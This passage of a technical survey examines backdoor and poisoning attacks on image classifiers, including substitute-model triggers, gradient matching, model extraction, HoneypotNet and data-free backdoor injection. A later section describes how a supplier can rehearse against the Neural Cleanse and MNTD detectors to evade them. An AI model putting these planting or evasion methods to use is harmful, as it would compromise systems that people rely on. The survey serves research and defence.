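choose δ to minimise A(θ*), where θ* minimises the training loss on the images xᵢ + δᵢ

Here δ stands for the small changes to the poisoned images, and θ* for the weights that the victim's training then produces. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when images with the trigger receive the target label. To compare two versions of δ exactly, the attacker would have to train a network on each, and there are far too many versions to try. A substitute model lets the attacker estimate the comparison instead. The attacker can use the model to disguise the poisoned images, design the trigger or choose what to poison.

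### Matching features or gradients

Hidden Trigger, an attack from 2020, keeps the trigger out of the training data. To make cats with a certain patch pass as dogs, for example, the attacker uses the substitute model to make slight changes to the pixels of ordinary dog photographs. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, each altered image still looks like the target class, here a dog, but its features are close to those of the triggered image, a cat with the patch. The label therefore still looks correct to people. The victim's network learns to classify such features as dog, and later classifies a cat with the patch the same way.

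This works only if the victim's network has similar features. Souri and colleagues say Hidden Trigger succeeds in transfer learning, where a victim typically keeps most layers of an existing network fixed and trains a new final layer. If those layers come from a public download, the attacker can download them too, and the match between the dog and the patched cat carries over exactly. A victim who trains from scratch gets different features, and the match may not hold.

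Sleeper Agent, from 2022, is an attack on networks that the victim trains from scratch. Its attacker matches gradients instead of features. A gradient here is the list of changes to the weights that would raise a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The attacker alters N images to

minimise 1 − (1/N) Σ cos(gᵢ, g_A)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on altered image i, and g_A is the gradient of the attacker's loss. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If the attacker brings the whole expression close to 0, each training step on the altered images also moves the weights in the direction that installs the backdoor. The victim's program is simply learning from correctly labelled dogs.

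A gradient has one entry for every weight, so a gradient from one architecture has no direct counterpart in another. Even when the substitute has the same architecture as the victim, the attacker matches gradients at particular settings of the substitute's weights, while the victim's weights change throughout training. The attacker has to assume that an alteration with the right effect on one network will have a similar effect on others.

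The attack also assumes that the attacker can access the training set and alter a small part of it, which Souri and colleagues call the standard threat model for this line of work. In their baseline tests, the attacker also knows the architecture, a setting they call gray-box. The backdoor works on only one source class, and the attack still needs a fair number of poisoned images. Souri and colleagues report that Sleeper Agent succeeds just over 10% of the time with 25 poisoned images, and note that existing backdoor attacks weaken with fewer than 100.

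### Optimising the trigger

Narcissus (2023) keeps the trigger in the training images but uses a substitute model to design it. The attacker adjusts a faint pattern until it pushes the substitute's prediction towards the target class. Another network can easily learn this pattern because it exaggerates features already associated with the label.

*Eminence*, the attack that Feng and colleagues built, works differently, although they first present it in similar terms, as pulling triggered images towards the centre of the target class. The loss they actually minimise doesn't mention a target class:

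minimise the average of ‖F(t(xᵢ)) − F(t(xⱼ))‖ over pairs of images

F gives the substitute's features for an image, and t adds the trigger. The attacker looks for a single pattern that gives all triggered images similar features in the substitute, whatever they show. The pairs mix classes, so Feng and colleagues argue that the triggered images will gather in a sparsely populated region between the classes. For example, cats might lie around −1 on a line and dogs around +1, with almost nothing near 0. If the trigger moves every image to about 0, a few training images there with the label "dog" can lead the network to assign the whole region to dogs, because hardly any other training images there have a different label.

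The case for *Eminence* rests on its experiments rather than on the two proofs that Feng and colleagues offer. The first proof, that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned images, assumes that the training loss curves upwards in every direction around the clean solution and that each poisoned image contributes independently. Feng and colleagues call the assumption about the loss strong, and deep networks generally don't satisfy it. The second proof, that the triggered images end up between the classes, assumes that the centre of those images already lies roughly midway between every pair of classes.

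These cover six architectures and three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The attacker poisons 0.01% of the training set, or five images on either CIFAR dataset. For the Transformers, the substitute in the gray-box and black-box settings is a convolutional network, ResNet-34. Averaging the published success rates over networks, datasets and both kinds of labelling gives:

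| Victim models | White-box: average (range) | Gray-box: average (range) | Black-box: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 99.1% (94.3–100%) | 99.7% (96.2–100%) | 99.9% (99.0–100%) |
| Three Transformers | 99.1% (93.8–100%) | 94.6% (90.2–99.8%) | 93.3% (87.4–99.6%) |

On the Transformers, using the wrong architecture lowers the attack's success rate by about 4.5 points, and going from gray-box to black-box lowers it by little more than one. On the convolutional networks, success rises slightly as the attacker knows less. Extra knowledge can't really hurt, since a white-box attacker can ignore it, so these small differences probably reflect chance or some other change in the set-up. Feng and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, which would help show whether chance explains them.

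Feng and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls by less than 0.5 points, but their results for convolutional networks on TinyImageNet show losses of 2.2 to 7.6 points. Altering one image in 10,000 shouldn't lower accuracy that much, and their theory predicts a loss proportional to the share of poisoned images. Something else may have differed between the clean and poisoned training runs.

They also don't report how well the trigger works on a network trained only on clean data. A pattern that makes all images look alike could lead even that network to assign them all the same label. If that were the target label, the five poisoned images would have contributed very little.

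The attacker needs some images to optimise the trigger on. With a set 5% as large as the victim's (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), the success rate was between 89.9% and 92.5%. With 15% to 20%, it was at least 99.5%. An attacker who inserts five images may therefore need a private set of several thousand.

### Choosing what to poison

The attacker can also keep the trigger unchanged and use the substitute to choose which images carry it. Nguyen and colleagues consider a supplier who provides all the pictures for one class, such as a plant species that grows in only one region. The supplier sees none of the other classes and knows nothing about the victim's network. Earlier selection methods trained a substitute on the full labelled dataset, which this supplier couldn't do.

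Nguyen and colleagues pass the target-class pictures through a network that anyone can download, measure how far each lies from its nearest neighbours in feature space, and put the trigger on the most isolated ones. A typical choice would be an aeroplane photographed from an odd angle, which is hard to recognise, so the victim's network will rely more on the trigger. They checked these scores against a standard measure of difficulty from a substitute trained on all the classes. The correlation was 0.504, so the downloaded network is a useful but imperfect guide.

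The table gives success rates when the attacker poisons 10% of the target class, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10 and 150 on German traffic signs. Each cell lists the rate for random selection first, then the rate for selection with a downloaded network that learned from unlabeled images.

| Victim model and data | Small patch | Faint overlaid picture | Faint wave pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 45.01% → 91.68% | 37.55% → 52.90% | 60.54% → 80.59% |
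| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 78.39% → 82.60% | 23.84% → 42.23% | 45.54% → 70.23% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 11.26% → 47.20% | 23.10% → 38.63% | 35.55% → 45.00% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 5.80% → 10.91% | 41.54% → 47.97% | 48.07% → 57.12% |

VGG19 is another convolutional network and ViT is a Transformer. Selection helps on all of them, which makes sense because an oddly posed aeroplane is likely to be hard for any network. The gains are smaller on traffic signs, which look very different from the photographs the downloaded network was trained on. Selection also does little for a trigger that the victim barely learns. On a second Transformer trained on the signs, it raised the patch's success rate only from 6.66% to 7.49%.

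The supplier could instead train a substitute on the target class together with unrelated public photographs. That takes more work and usually gave worse results on CIFAR-10. With VGG19 and the wave pattern on the traffic signs, one version reached 28.98%, below the 33.90% from picking images at random. Selection can still help an attacker who has only part of the target class. With access to a fifth of the aeroplanes and 250 of them poisoned, it reached 68.92%, compared with 45.27% for random choice.

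Choosing which images to poison also helps when the trigger is optimised. Nguyen and colleagues ran Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, three times for each way of choosing them. Success averaged 13.06% with easy images, 56.16% with random ones and 89.65% with hard ones. With so few images, an unlucky draw could make an attack look much weaker than it is, which may be another reason published results for Narcissus disagree so widely.

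Souri and colleagues generate the starting images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They adjust each step slightly to lower the gradient-matching loss. The result should still look like an ordinary dog, but it gives an attack such as Sleeper Agent a better starting point than a real photograph. They report much higher success than earlier attacks, with fewer poisoned images.

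An attacker who controls the labels can also use one trigger to send different classes to different targets. Wang, Tian and colleagues call this an all-to-X attack, where X is the number of target classes. This is harder for a network to learn than a single-target attack, because the network must still recognise what the picture shows to choose the matching target. At a poisoning rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10, the success rate falls from 87.8% with one target to 43.8% with ten.

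Wang, Tian and colleagues use a substitute model to choose the target class for each source class. They average the substitute's features for each class, group similar classes and assign each group a target far away in feature space. For example, cats and dogs might both be misclassified as trucks, which is easier to learn than misclassifying them as birds. With five targets on CIFAR-10, this raised attack success by an average of 9.2 points over random assignment.

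They then kept the victim as a ResNet18 and varied the substitute, using a ResNet18, a VGG16 or a MobileNetV2 trained with either of two optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights). Across five poisoning rates, success stayed within 3.28 percentage points of the result with matching settings, and within one point in 18 of 25 comparisons. The largest gap came at the lowest poisoning rate, where success was 69.7% instead of 73.0%. Results at that rate also varied by several points between repeated runs.

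This is good evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture to choose an assignment of classes. It is much weaker evidence that triggers transfer, because the trigger was a plain white square designed without using any model. The substitute supplies only a short list of which class becomes which. Two quite different networks will often represent cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks, so they may well produce the same list.

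The best assignment for the network may also be useless to the attacker. An intruder who wants the door system to identify him as one particular employee can't leave the choice of employee to a clustering method. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that the attacker fix the assignments he needs and optimise the rest, but they leave the effect on the attack's success to future work.

### What the black-box tests take for granted

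Transfer tests of adversarial examples can give the attacker more knowledge of the target than the term "black-box" implies. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, reviewed 18 attacks and found that most had used substitute and target models with overlapping training data and class labels, even though the attacker was supposed to know nothing about the target.

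Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million images from the web, trained substitutes on a small selection of classes, and used them to design perturbations against models trained on ImageNet. With three substitutes each trained on two classes, the perturbations lowered the targets' accuracy by 33.63%. With 25 classes per substitute, the drop was 53.89%. It reached 57.80% when the substitutes were ImageNet models with the same 1,000 classes as the targets. For two sets of four substitutes, the drops were 67.50% and 71.93% when the substitutes shared the targets' data and classes, and at most 57.13% and 61.02% when they did not.

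The hidden knowledge added between 4 and 11 points over the best substitutes trained without it, and considerably more over the weakest. Even the strict version required some prior knowledge. Jalwana and colleagues searched for pictures using ImageNet's own class names, and the attacker had to assume that the target could recognise the objects in the attacked images.

Backdoor research needs a slightly different standard. Someone who sends an image to a finished classifier may really have seen none of its training data. A poisoning attacker has write access to some of that data, so it would be odd to assume that he has seen none of it. What matters is whether the test gives him more than the part he could plausibly reach. The attacks above assume the following:

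| Attack | What the substitute is for | Data the attacker has | What the attacker knows about the victim model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Trigger | Matching features | The training set | Most useful if the victim reuses published layers |
| Sleeper Agent | Matching gradients | The training set | The architecture, in the gray-box baseline |
| Narcissus | Optimising the trigger | Target-class images and public images | Nothing |
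| *Eminence* | Optimising the trigger | A sample like the victim's data, or only public and synthetic images | The architecture in the white-box setting, at most the model family in the others |
| *Wicked Oddities* | Choosing images | Some or all of the target class | Nothing |
| All-to-X | Choosing target labels | The whole training set | The training settings, or nothing |

The all-to-X study comes closest to the problem that Jalwana and colleagues describe. Wang, Tian and colleagues trained its substitute on the victim's own dataset, even when the attacker was supposed to lack knowledge of the victim. They define that knowledge as training details such as the architecture and optimiser, so their test matches their definition. But they also claim that the attack depends minimally on attacker knowledge in general, although they never tested an attacker with only part of the data. A data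 provider who contributes 1% of the images couldn't compute the average features of every class as they did.

In *Eminence*, Feng and colleagues don't name the dataset used to train the black-box attacker's substitute model. If it was another collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the attacker had a much better starting point than one with only medical scans would have. The number of classes is less of a concern here than in Jalwana's tests, because the loss for optimising the trigger uses no class labels.

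Nguyen and colleagues assume the least access to data, since their supplier sees only one class. The attack still relies on outside knowledge, because its downloaded networks were trained on ImageNet, whose everyday photographs are fairly similar to CIFAR-10's. The traffic-sign results are the better guide to an attack on an unusual system, because traffic signs lack that similarity to ImageNet.

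Researchers disagree about which attacks need data. Feng and colleagues list Narcissus as "data-free", while Yang and colleagues class it as not data-free in *Checkerboard*. Feng and colleagues don't define the term in their list. The closest they come is their black-box setting, which they also call data-free and in which the attacker has only public models and synthetic data. Narcissus doesn't meet that standard, because it uses real images of the target class. The label makes sense only if "data-free" means that the attacker needs nothing from the other classes. If the target class is dogs, a supplier of dog pictures already has the images the attack needs, but an outsider would first have to find some that resemble the victim's.

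Some transfer tests for adversarial examples also overstate success by counting any wrong answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a strong enough perturbation degrades the image so much that every model misclassifies it, whether or not the models share a weakness. Backdoor tests largely avoid this problem because an attack succeeds only if the victim model outputs the label the attacker chose.

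They also found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between two models of the same architecture when only one had been trained to resist them. This finding may matter more for backdoors. The backdoor tests described here varied the architecture, data and optimiser, but not that kind of training. A substitute with the right architecture could therefore still be a poor predictor of how an attack will work on a victim who trains in an unusual way.

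### When a substitute is worth its cost

For an attacker using a substitute model, getting the necessary data is usually harder than getting the computing power. The data needed ranges from part of one class in *Wicked Oddities* to the full training set for an all-to-X assignment. Downloading a network and passing a few thousand pictures through it takes little effort, and even training a small substitute is easy compared with gaining access to someone's training data.

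An attacker who controls labels and can insert a hundred images has little reason to use a substitute model, because the white square reached 87.8% success under those conditions without one. If the labels must stay correct, using a downloaded network to choose which images to poison gives the most improvement relative to what it requires, among these methods. With 250 poisoned aeroplane images, it raised the success of a simple patch on ResNet18 from 30.81% to 86.24%, and the attacker needed no images beyond the ones he was already supplying.

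The case for an optimised trigger is narrower. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled images and no substitute, so *Eminence* needs about fifteen fewer images. That might matter to an attacker who can insert only a handful. An optimised trigger might also help if the victim is likely to use a Transformer, since the checkerboard did poorly on Transformers trained from scratch while *Eminence* usually stayed above 90%. The two studies used different Transformers and triggers of different visibility, so this advantage is plausible but not established.

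Gradient matching assumes the most about the victim and performs poorly with few images. But it leaves no visible trigger in the training set, which makes it valuable to an attacker who can alter at least a hundred images and expects someone to inspect them.

A substitute also lets an attacker test triggers in advance, even when designing the attack requires no model. Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found which glasses and which stripes worked by training the victim model, checking the results and trying something else. A real attacker normally gets one attempt and may wait months to see the outcome. Without a substitute, he has to choose a trigger without testing it, so published success rates for model-free attacks probably overstate his chances, unless he copies a trigger that researchers have already tested on a similar system.

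## Can an attacker who can only query a model backdoor it?

An attacker who can only query a model cannot backdoor it as long as its weights stay fixed. When someone sends a photograph to an online classifier, the service runs it through the network and returns a label without changing the weights.

Query access can still help a backdoor attacker if he copies the model and plants a backdoor in the copy, or if the operator retrains the model on images that users submit.

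### Copying a model to fool the original

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed how much an attacker can do with queries alone. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted neural networks for its customers. After 36 hours they had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but MetaMind didn't reveal the classifier's architecture or weights. The researchers then acted as an attacker who could submit an image and see only the resulting label.

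The attacker began with 150 digits that MetaMind hadn't used for training, had the service label them, and trained a substitute model on the answers. So few images reveal little about where the service draws the line between, for example, a 4 and a 9. The attacker therefore made a new image x′ from each existing image x:

x′ = x + λ · sgn(∂F_c(x)/∂x)

F_c(x) is the substitute's score for c, the label the service gave to x. The sign function, sgn, shows only whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers that score, and λ is the step size. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels are especially informative. The attacker had the service label these images, retrained the substitute and repeated the process. Each round doubled the number of images.

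After six rounds, the attacker used the substitute to make adversarial examples, shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the substitute's error. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. In a second test, the attacker trained a substitute on 6,400 images expanded from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, and the classifier mislabelled 78.72% of the resulting adversarial examples. The attack worked even though the two substitutes classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of ordinary digits correctly.

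To reach 84.24%, the attacker changed pixels by up to 30% of the full brightness range, although people could still read the digits. Any wrong label counted as a success, and with larger changes most of the altered digits were classified as 4s or 8s, so the attacker had little control over the answer. When Papernot and colleagues tried nine substitutes against a model of their own, success ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best substitute shared the target's architecture, although they say the substitute's architecture has a limited effect.

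The method also works on some phone apps. In *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021), Cao, Fan and colleagues studied ten Android apps for tasks such as identifying flowers, actors and skin cancer. They added code to their own copy of each app to make it label photographs they chose, then trained substitute models on those labels. Their adversarial examples succeeded 66.60% of the time on average, counting only images that the app had classified correctly before they were altered.

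### Why a backdoor does not transfer in the same way

Adversarial examples carry over from a copy to the original because the two networks have learned similar boundaries between classes and so have similar weaknesses. A planted backdoor comes from the images the attacker adds to the copy's training data. Suppose he trains his copy of MetaMind's classifier on digits with a white square in the corner, all labeled 7, until it classifies any digit with the square as a 7. MetaMind's network has never trained on those images, so adding the square to a 3 shouldn't make the network classify it as a 7.

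*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes "natural backdoors", which are patches and other triggers that cause consistent errors in models trained on clean data, without any tampering. They result from flaws in the dataset or the training. An attacker may be able to exploit one, but he has to find a trigger that works and can't choose it freely.

In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) call their query-only attack a black-box backdoor. The attacker searches for a mask, a fixed set of changes to different regions of an image, that makes a classifier perform a second task. With the right mask, a digit classifier answered "4" for a handwritten A and "8" for a B with 96.45% accuracy. The researchers then used a classifier that detects sexual and violent images to sort photographs of faces. It separated Black from white people with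 73% to 86% accuracy over three runs, but separated people by gender or age with only 64% to 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

This attack changes no weights, as Cerreta and Costa acknowledge, and other users get the same answers as before. It misuses a capability the classifier already has, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. The search can also take about ten million queries, because it tests 32 masks on 800 images in each of up to 400 rounds. The researchers ran the classifier on their own computer, but an attacker using a hosted service would have to pay for those queries or get around its query limits.

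### Planting a backdoor in a copy

Training a copy of a model from its answers is called model extraction. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between the copy's accuracy and its fidelity. An accurate copy gives correct answers, while a faithful copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. If a model and its copy are each right on 90 of 100 images but make mistakes on different ones, they agree on only 80. Fidelity matters to someone who wants to find the original's weaknesses, while accuracy matters more to someone who wants other people to use the copy.

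*B3* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the second kind of attacker, a malicious model provider who wants to offer a valuable model, perhaps one that depends on rare training data, but has neither the data nor the model. He queries an existing service with a carefully constructed set of images and trains a copy on the answers. He then designs a trigger around the neuron with the most influence on the target label and plants the backdoor. That neuron must be in the copy, since he can't see the original's neurons.

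Gong and colleagues tested the attack on simulated services and on a commercial interface from Alibaba Cloud. The abstract of *B3* reports a high attack success rate, high accuracy on ordinary images and a limited query budget, but gives no figures. Other extraction research gives some idea of how many queries might be needed. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) used about 1,000 to 8,500 queries on text and image models, and its copies reached roughly 60% to 95% of the original's accuracy. If the original is 90% accurate, the copy would be about 54% to 86% accurate. Few users would want a copy at the low end, so an attacker who provides the copy to users may have to spend more on queries than one who only needs adversarial examples. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) assumes a limited budget because hosted services often charge for each query.

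The backdoor is in the attacker's copy of the model, so it endangers people who use that copy. The original service's weights never change, and its customers keep getting the same answers. The original's owner is a victim of theft, though Gong and colleagues' term "victim model" can give the impression that the service itself was backdoored. "Black-box" describes only the attacker's access to the original, since he trains the copy himself.

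The original service can limit queries to make its model harder to copy, but it can't check what other people download. Someone choosing a model has to ask where it came from, because the original service's security doesn't protect them from a backdoored copy.

### Services that retrain on user submissions

If an operator retrains a model on photographs that its users submit, they have a limited form of write access.

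An attacker's control over the training data depends partly on who labels the photographs he submits. If a plant-identification app trains on users' corrections, he can submit both a picture and a false label, as in dirty-label poisoning. If the operator's staff label the pictures, he is limited to clean-label poisoning unless they make mistakes. Some operators may use the model's own predictions as labels, and then he can query the model first to see which label a picture is likely to get.

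How the operator selects images also affects how hard the attack is. If the operator keeps one in every hundred submissions at random, an attacker who needs 50 poisoned images in the training set has to submit about 5,000. Filters that remove duplicates or limit each account's contribution would make this harder. But an attacker who can query the model after each update can check whether the trigger works and adjust his next submissions.

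The experiments described so far don't show how well this would work on a real vision service. Papernot and colleagues attacked models whose weights stayed fixed, as did Cerreta and Costa. The poisoning attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues needed few images, but both groups put those images directly into the training set, without having to get them past an operator's filters. Their results show that a service could learn a backdoor from submitted images, but not how many submissions an attacker would need.

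Cerreta and Costa describe MetaPoison, a clean-label poisoning attack that its developers also aimed at hosted services that automatically train a model on a customer's data. They note that the attacker still needs effective control over the training pipeline. In the MetaMind experiment, the person who uploaded the 50,000 digits could have poisoned them, but a stranger querying the finished classifier could not.

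### When the owner backdoors the copy

Model extraction also lets the owner of the original model tamper with the copy, because the thief trains the copy on labels that the owner's service chooses. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to plant backdoors in stolen copies.

The owner can't put a trigger on the thief's images, because the thief chooses them. The solution is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many different images towards the same class. The owner replaces the last layer of the model with a new "honeypot" layer. He then trains a small model on its answers to imitate the thief's copy, and adjusts a square pattern until that model gives the target label to images carrying it. Finally, he adjusts the honeypot layer, H, to

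minimise L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), y′)

F is the original model, δ is the trigger and y′ is the target label. L measures how far an answer is from the desired one. The first term keeps the answers to ordinary images close to the original model's, and the second trains the layer to give the target label when the trigger is present. The owner repeats these steps 30 times. A network trained on the resulting service's answers to ordinary images acquires the same weakness, even though none of those images contains the trigger.

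Wang, Gu and colleagues tested the defence against five extraction methods, each with 30,000 queries. The table shows two of them. KnockoffNets trains on the probabilities the service returns, while BlackBox Dissector uses only the labels. CUBS200 covers 200 bird species, and Caltech256 covers 256 kinds of objects.

| Service's training data | Clean accuracy of a KnockoffNets copy, without → with the honeypot | Attack success, KnockoffNets | Attack success, BlackBox Dissector |
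|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96% → 82.28% | 54.88% | 76.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.66% → 50.59% | 85.61% | 79.87% |
| CUBS200 | 61.25% → 60.04% | 78.38% | 92.61% |
| Caltech256 | 73.25% → 69.03% | 79.04% | 78.90% |

These success rates exclude images that already belong to the target class. Copies of an unprotected service gave the target label to less than 2% of the remaining images when the trigger was added, so nearly all of the effect comes from the honeypot. A thief would find the small loss of clean accuracy hard to notice because he has no unprotected copy for comparison. Ignoring the probabilities and using only the labels doesn't help him either.

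The backdoor's success rate depends partly on the architecture the thief chooses. For copies made with KnockoffNets, it ranged from 51.68% to 97.16% across five architectures, this time measured on all triggered images. The backdoor also remained in a CIFAR-10 copy after attempts to prune the responsible neurons using 500 or 1,000 clean images.

The defence may carry a risk for the owner, although Wang, Gu and colleagues argue that it adds none because the backdoor exists only in the honeypot layer. That layer produces the answers customers receive, and its training rewards the target label when the trigger is present, so anyone who discovered the trigger could presumably try it on the service. The trigger may be hard to keep secret. A thief can examine his own copy as closely as he likes, and Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally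 broken*, constructed working alternative triggers for poisoned classifiers without knowing the original ones.

A honeypot could leave an attacker like the one in *B3* distributing a model that carries the owner's backdoor as well as his own. The owner could submit triggered images to the suspect model and treat an unusually high rate of the target label, for example above 10%, as evidence of theft. The owner could also use the trigger to make the copy fail. An attacker who only wants to compute adversarial examples faces less risk, because he never needs to release his copy. Wang, Gu and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial examples computed on a honeypot copy still fool the original.

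## What does control of a model before its release make possible?

Training a large vision model can take weeks on several graphics processors. Many users therefore pay someone else to train one, or download a finished model and adapt it, as Gu and colleagues pointed out in 2017. The supplier of such a model can plant a backdoor without getting images into anyone else's training set. The supplier may have trained the model, or may have altered and republished someone else's clean model.

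A poisoning attacker has to work through the victim's training program, which only fits the model to the labels in its data. A supplier runs the training himself, so he can choose what the loss function rewards. He can also measure clean accuracy and attack success on the exact model that victims will download, and keep adjusting it until both are high enough. If a trigger proved as weak as the faint black-framed glasses of Chen and colleagues, he would notice before release and pick another.

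### Planting a backdoor without the original data

Someone who republishes another developer's model has its weights but often not its training images, which many developers keep private. Without those images, retraining can easily damage what the model has already learned. Retraining can also change the model too little, as Liu, Ma and colleagues found in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), the paper that introduced TrojanNN. They continued training the face recognition network VGG-Face on triggered photographs of new people, with a method that changes the weights only slightly. The network then gave the target label to 99% of such photographs, but to only 36% of triggered photographs of people in its original training data, because the features of those faces still outweighed the trigger.

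TrojanNN uses the model itself to design the trigger. The attacker first chooses a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo, and a well-connected neuron in a middle layer of the network. The attacker then adjusts the pixels inside the logo until that neuron responds strongly. In one example, the neuron's value rises from 0.1 to 10.

He then makes a substitute for the missing training images of each person the network can recognise. He starts from an average face and adjusts its pixels until the network classifies it as that person with very high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the person, but retraining on it preserves the network's ability to recognise them. Finally, he retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output on two versions of every reconstructed image. The plain version keeps its own label, and the version with the trigger gets the target label.

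Liu and colleagues tested this on five networks, which dealt with faces, ages, speech, sentence sentiment and simulated driving. On average, the altered networks made 2.35% more errors on ordinary data, and the trigger worked on 96.58% of inputs from the original datasets. Two of the networks don't process images, so these averages are only a rough guide to vision models.

The attacker also had to accept whatever pattern the method computed inside the logo. When Liu and colleagues started from an arbitrary trigger and strengthened the neurons that happened to respond to it, the face network's accuracy was 65% and the trigger worked 64% of the time. An ordinary logo affects many neurons, all of them only slightly.

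Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, did without both the reconstructed images and the computed trigger. Their attacker fine-tunes the clean model on substitute data, which are images with no necessary connection to the model's task. With f for the clean model and f′ for the backdoored one, the objective is to

minimise Σ L(f′(x), f(x)) + λ Σ L(f′(x + t), y′)

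Here x is an unrelated image, t the trigger, y′ the target label and L the loss. The term before λ keeps the outputs of f′ close to those of f. It needs no correct labels, so the attacker can use a photograph of a rabbit with a traffic-sign network, training f′ to give the photograph the same scores as f does. The other term plants the backdoor. The attacker adjusts λ during training, raising it when f′ is learning the backdoor too slowly and lowering it when the outputs of f′ on images without the trigger move away from those of f.

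| Task and victim model | Substitute data | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, small convolutional network | Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 98.08% → 96.10% | 94.46% |
| Faces, VGG-Face | Faces from another collection | 79.08% → 77.22% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ViT | Celebrity faces | 80.56% → 80.22% | 100% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | Celebrity faces | 70.52% → 70.16% | 99.31% |
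| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-100, without images shared with CIFAR-10 | 90.38% → 89.37% | 99.71% |

The traffic-sign and ImageNet results are the strictest tests because their substitute images have the least in common with the task. A second comparison in the paper gives slightly lower accuracies for the two ImageNet models, 79.74% and 69.87%, so their accuracy losses may be closer to 0.8 and 0.7 points.

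The result depends mostly on the choice of objective. When Lv and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet models on the celebrity faces with the loss from BadNets, the trigger still worked almost every time, but clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Keeping λ fixed lowered the traffic-sign network's accuracy by 10.67 points. An attacker who can only add images to a training set can't add a term to the victim's loss function, so they can't use this remedy.

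On VGG-Face, with the same kind of trigger, the attack succeeded 96.86% of the time, compared with a published 95.5% for TrojanNN. Lv and colleagues also report that it took 14 minutes, compared with about 5,230 for TrojanNN. The time comparison is weak because Liu and colleagues ran TrojanNN on a laptop, and Lv and colleagues couldn't match the published TrojanNN results on their own, much faster machine.

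Substitute data solve a different problem from a substitute model, because the attacker has the actual model and lacks only its training images. The model's response to the trigger has to carry over from one kind of image to another. Some of that response was lost with the traffic signs, where the attack success rate was 94.46%, compared with 98.12% on the everyday objects.

The attacker can also estimate the damage to clean accuracy without the original images, by comparing the outputs of f and f′ on the substitute data. For the traffic-sign network, the similarity was 0.9934 on the objects and 0.9981 on real signs, where 1 means the outputs are proportional. For CIFAR-10, the estimate was too favourable, at 0.9999 compared with a true value of 0.9746.

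### Rehearsing against known detectors

A supplier can run published detectors on his own model before releasing it. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that pushes images towards a single label, and flags a possible backdoor when the anomaly index is above 2. On CIFAR-10 models that Lv and colleagues had backdoored, the target label scored 2.39 with a trigger 4 pixels wide and 5.05 with one 6 pixels wide, but 0.98 and 0.71 with triggers 8 and 12 pixels wide. An attacker who sees these results can choose the 8-pixel trigger. It also works 99.71% of the time, compared with 51.97% for the 4-pixel trigger, although it covers 6.25% of the image.

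The attacker has to repeat this rehearsal for each task. On CIFAR-100, Neural Cleanse still caught the 8-pixel trigger and missed only triggers of 12 pixels or more. Lv and colleagues also suggest adding evasion to the training objective. The attacker would run the detector during training, take the pattern it finds, and penalise the model for changing its prediction when that pattern appears.

Even a detector that often works can be of limited use against a supplier who can make another model and try again. MNTD, a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones, flagged 43.75% of 256 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. A supplier could make several backdoored models, test them with MNTD, and publish one that it doesn't flag, as long as his victims use the same version of MNTD that he did.

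### Backdoors that the victim completes

A supplier who knows everything about his model may know little about how the victim will use it. For example, a company that downloads a network for recognising celebrities will usually want it to recognise employees instead. When the company adapts the network by transfer learning, it replaces the final layer, which removes the original labels, including the attacker's target label.

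Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *Regula Sub-rosa* that this completely disrupts an ordinary backdoor. That slightly overstates the effect. In the Swedish-sign test by Gu and colleagues, the trigger still lowered accuracy, but it no longer produced the attacker's chosen label.

Yao and colleagues therefore attach the trigger to features in the middle of the network, which they call a latent backdoor. Suppose an attacker wants to pass as Anna, who works for a company that has no face recognition system yet. He retrains the celebrity network on photographs of Anna and of other people. He then computes a trigger and adjusts the weights so that, at a chosen layer, any face with the trigger produces nearly the same features as Anna's. Before publishing the network, he changes the final layer so that Anna is no longer among its labels.

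When the company later adapts the network to its staff using clean photographs, it completes the backdoor itself. The new final layer learns to label Anna's features "Anna", then gives the same label to anyone with the trigger. Checking each of the published network's labels wouldn't have found the backdoor, because "Anna" wasn't among them.

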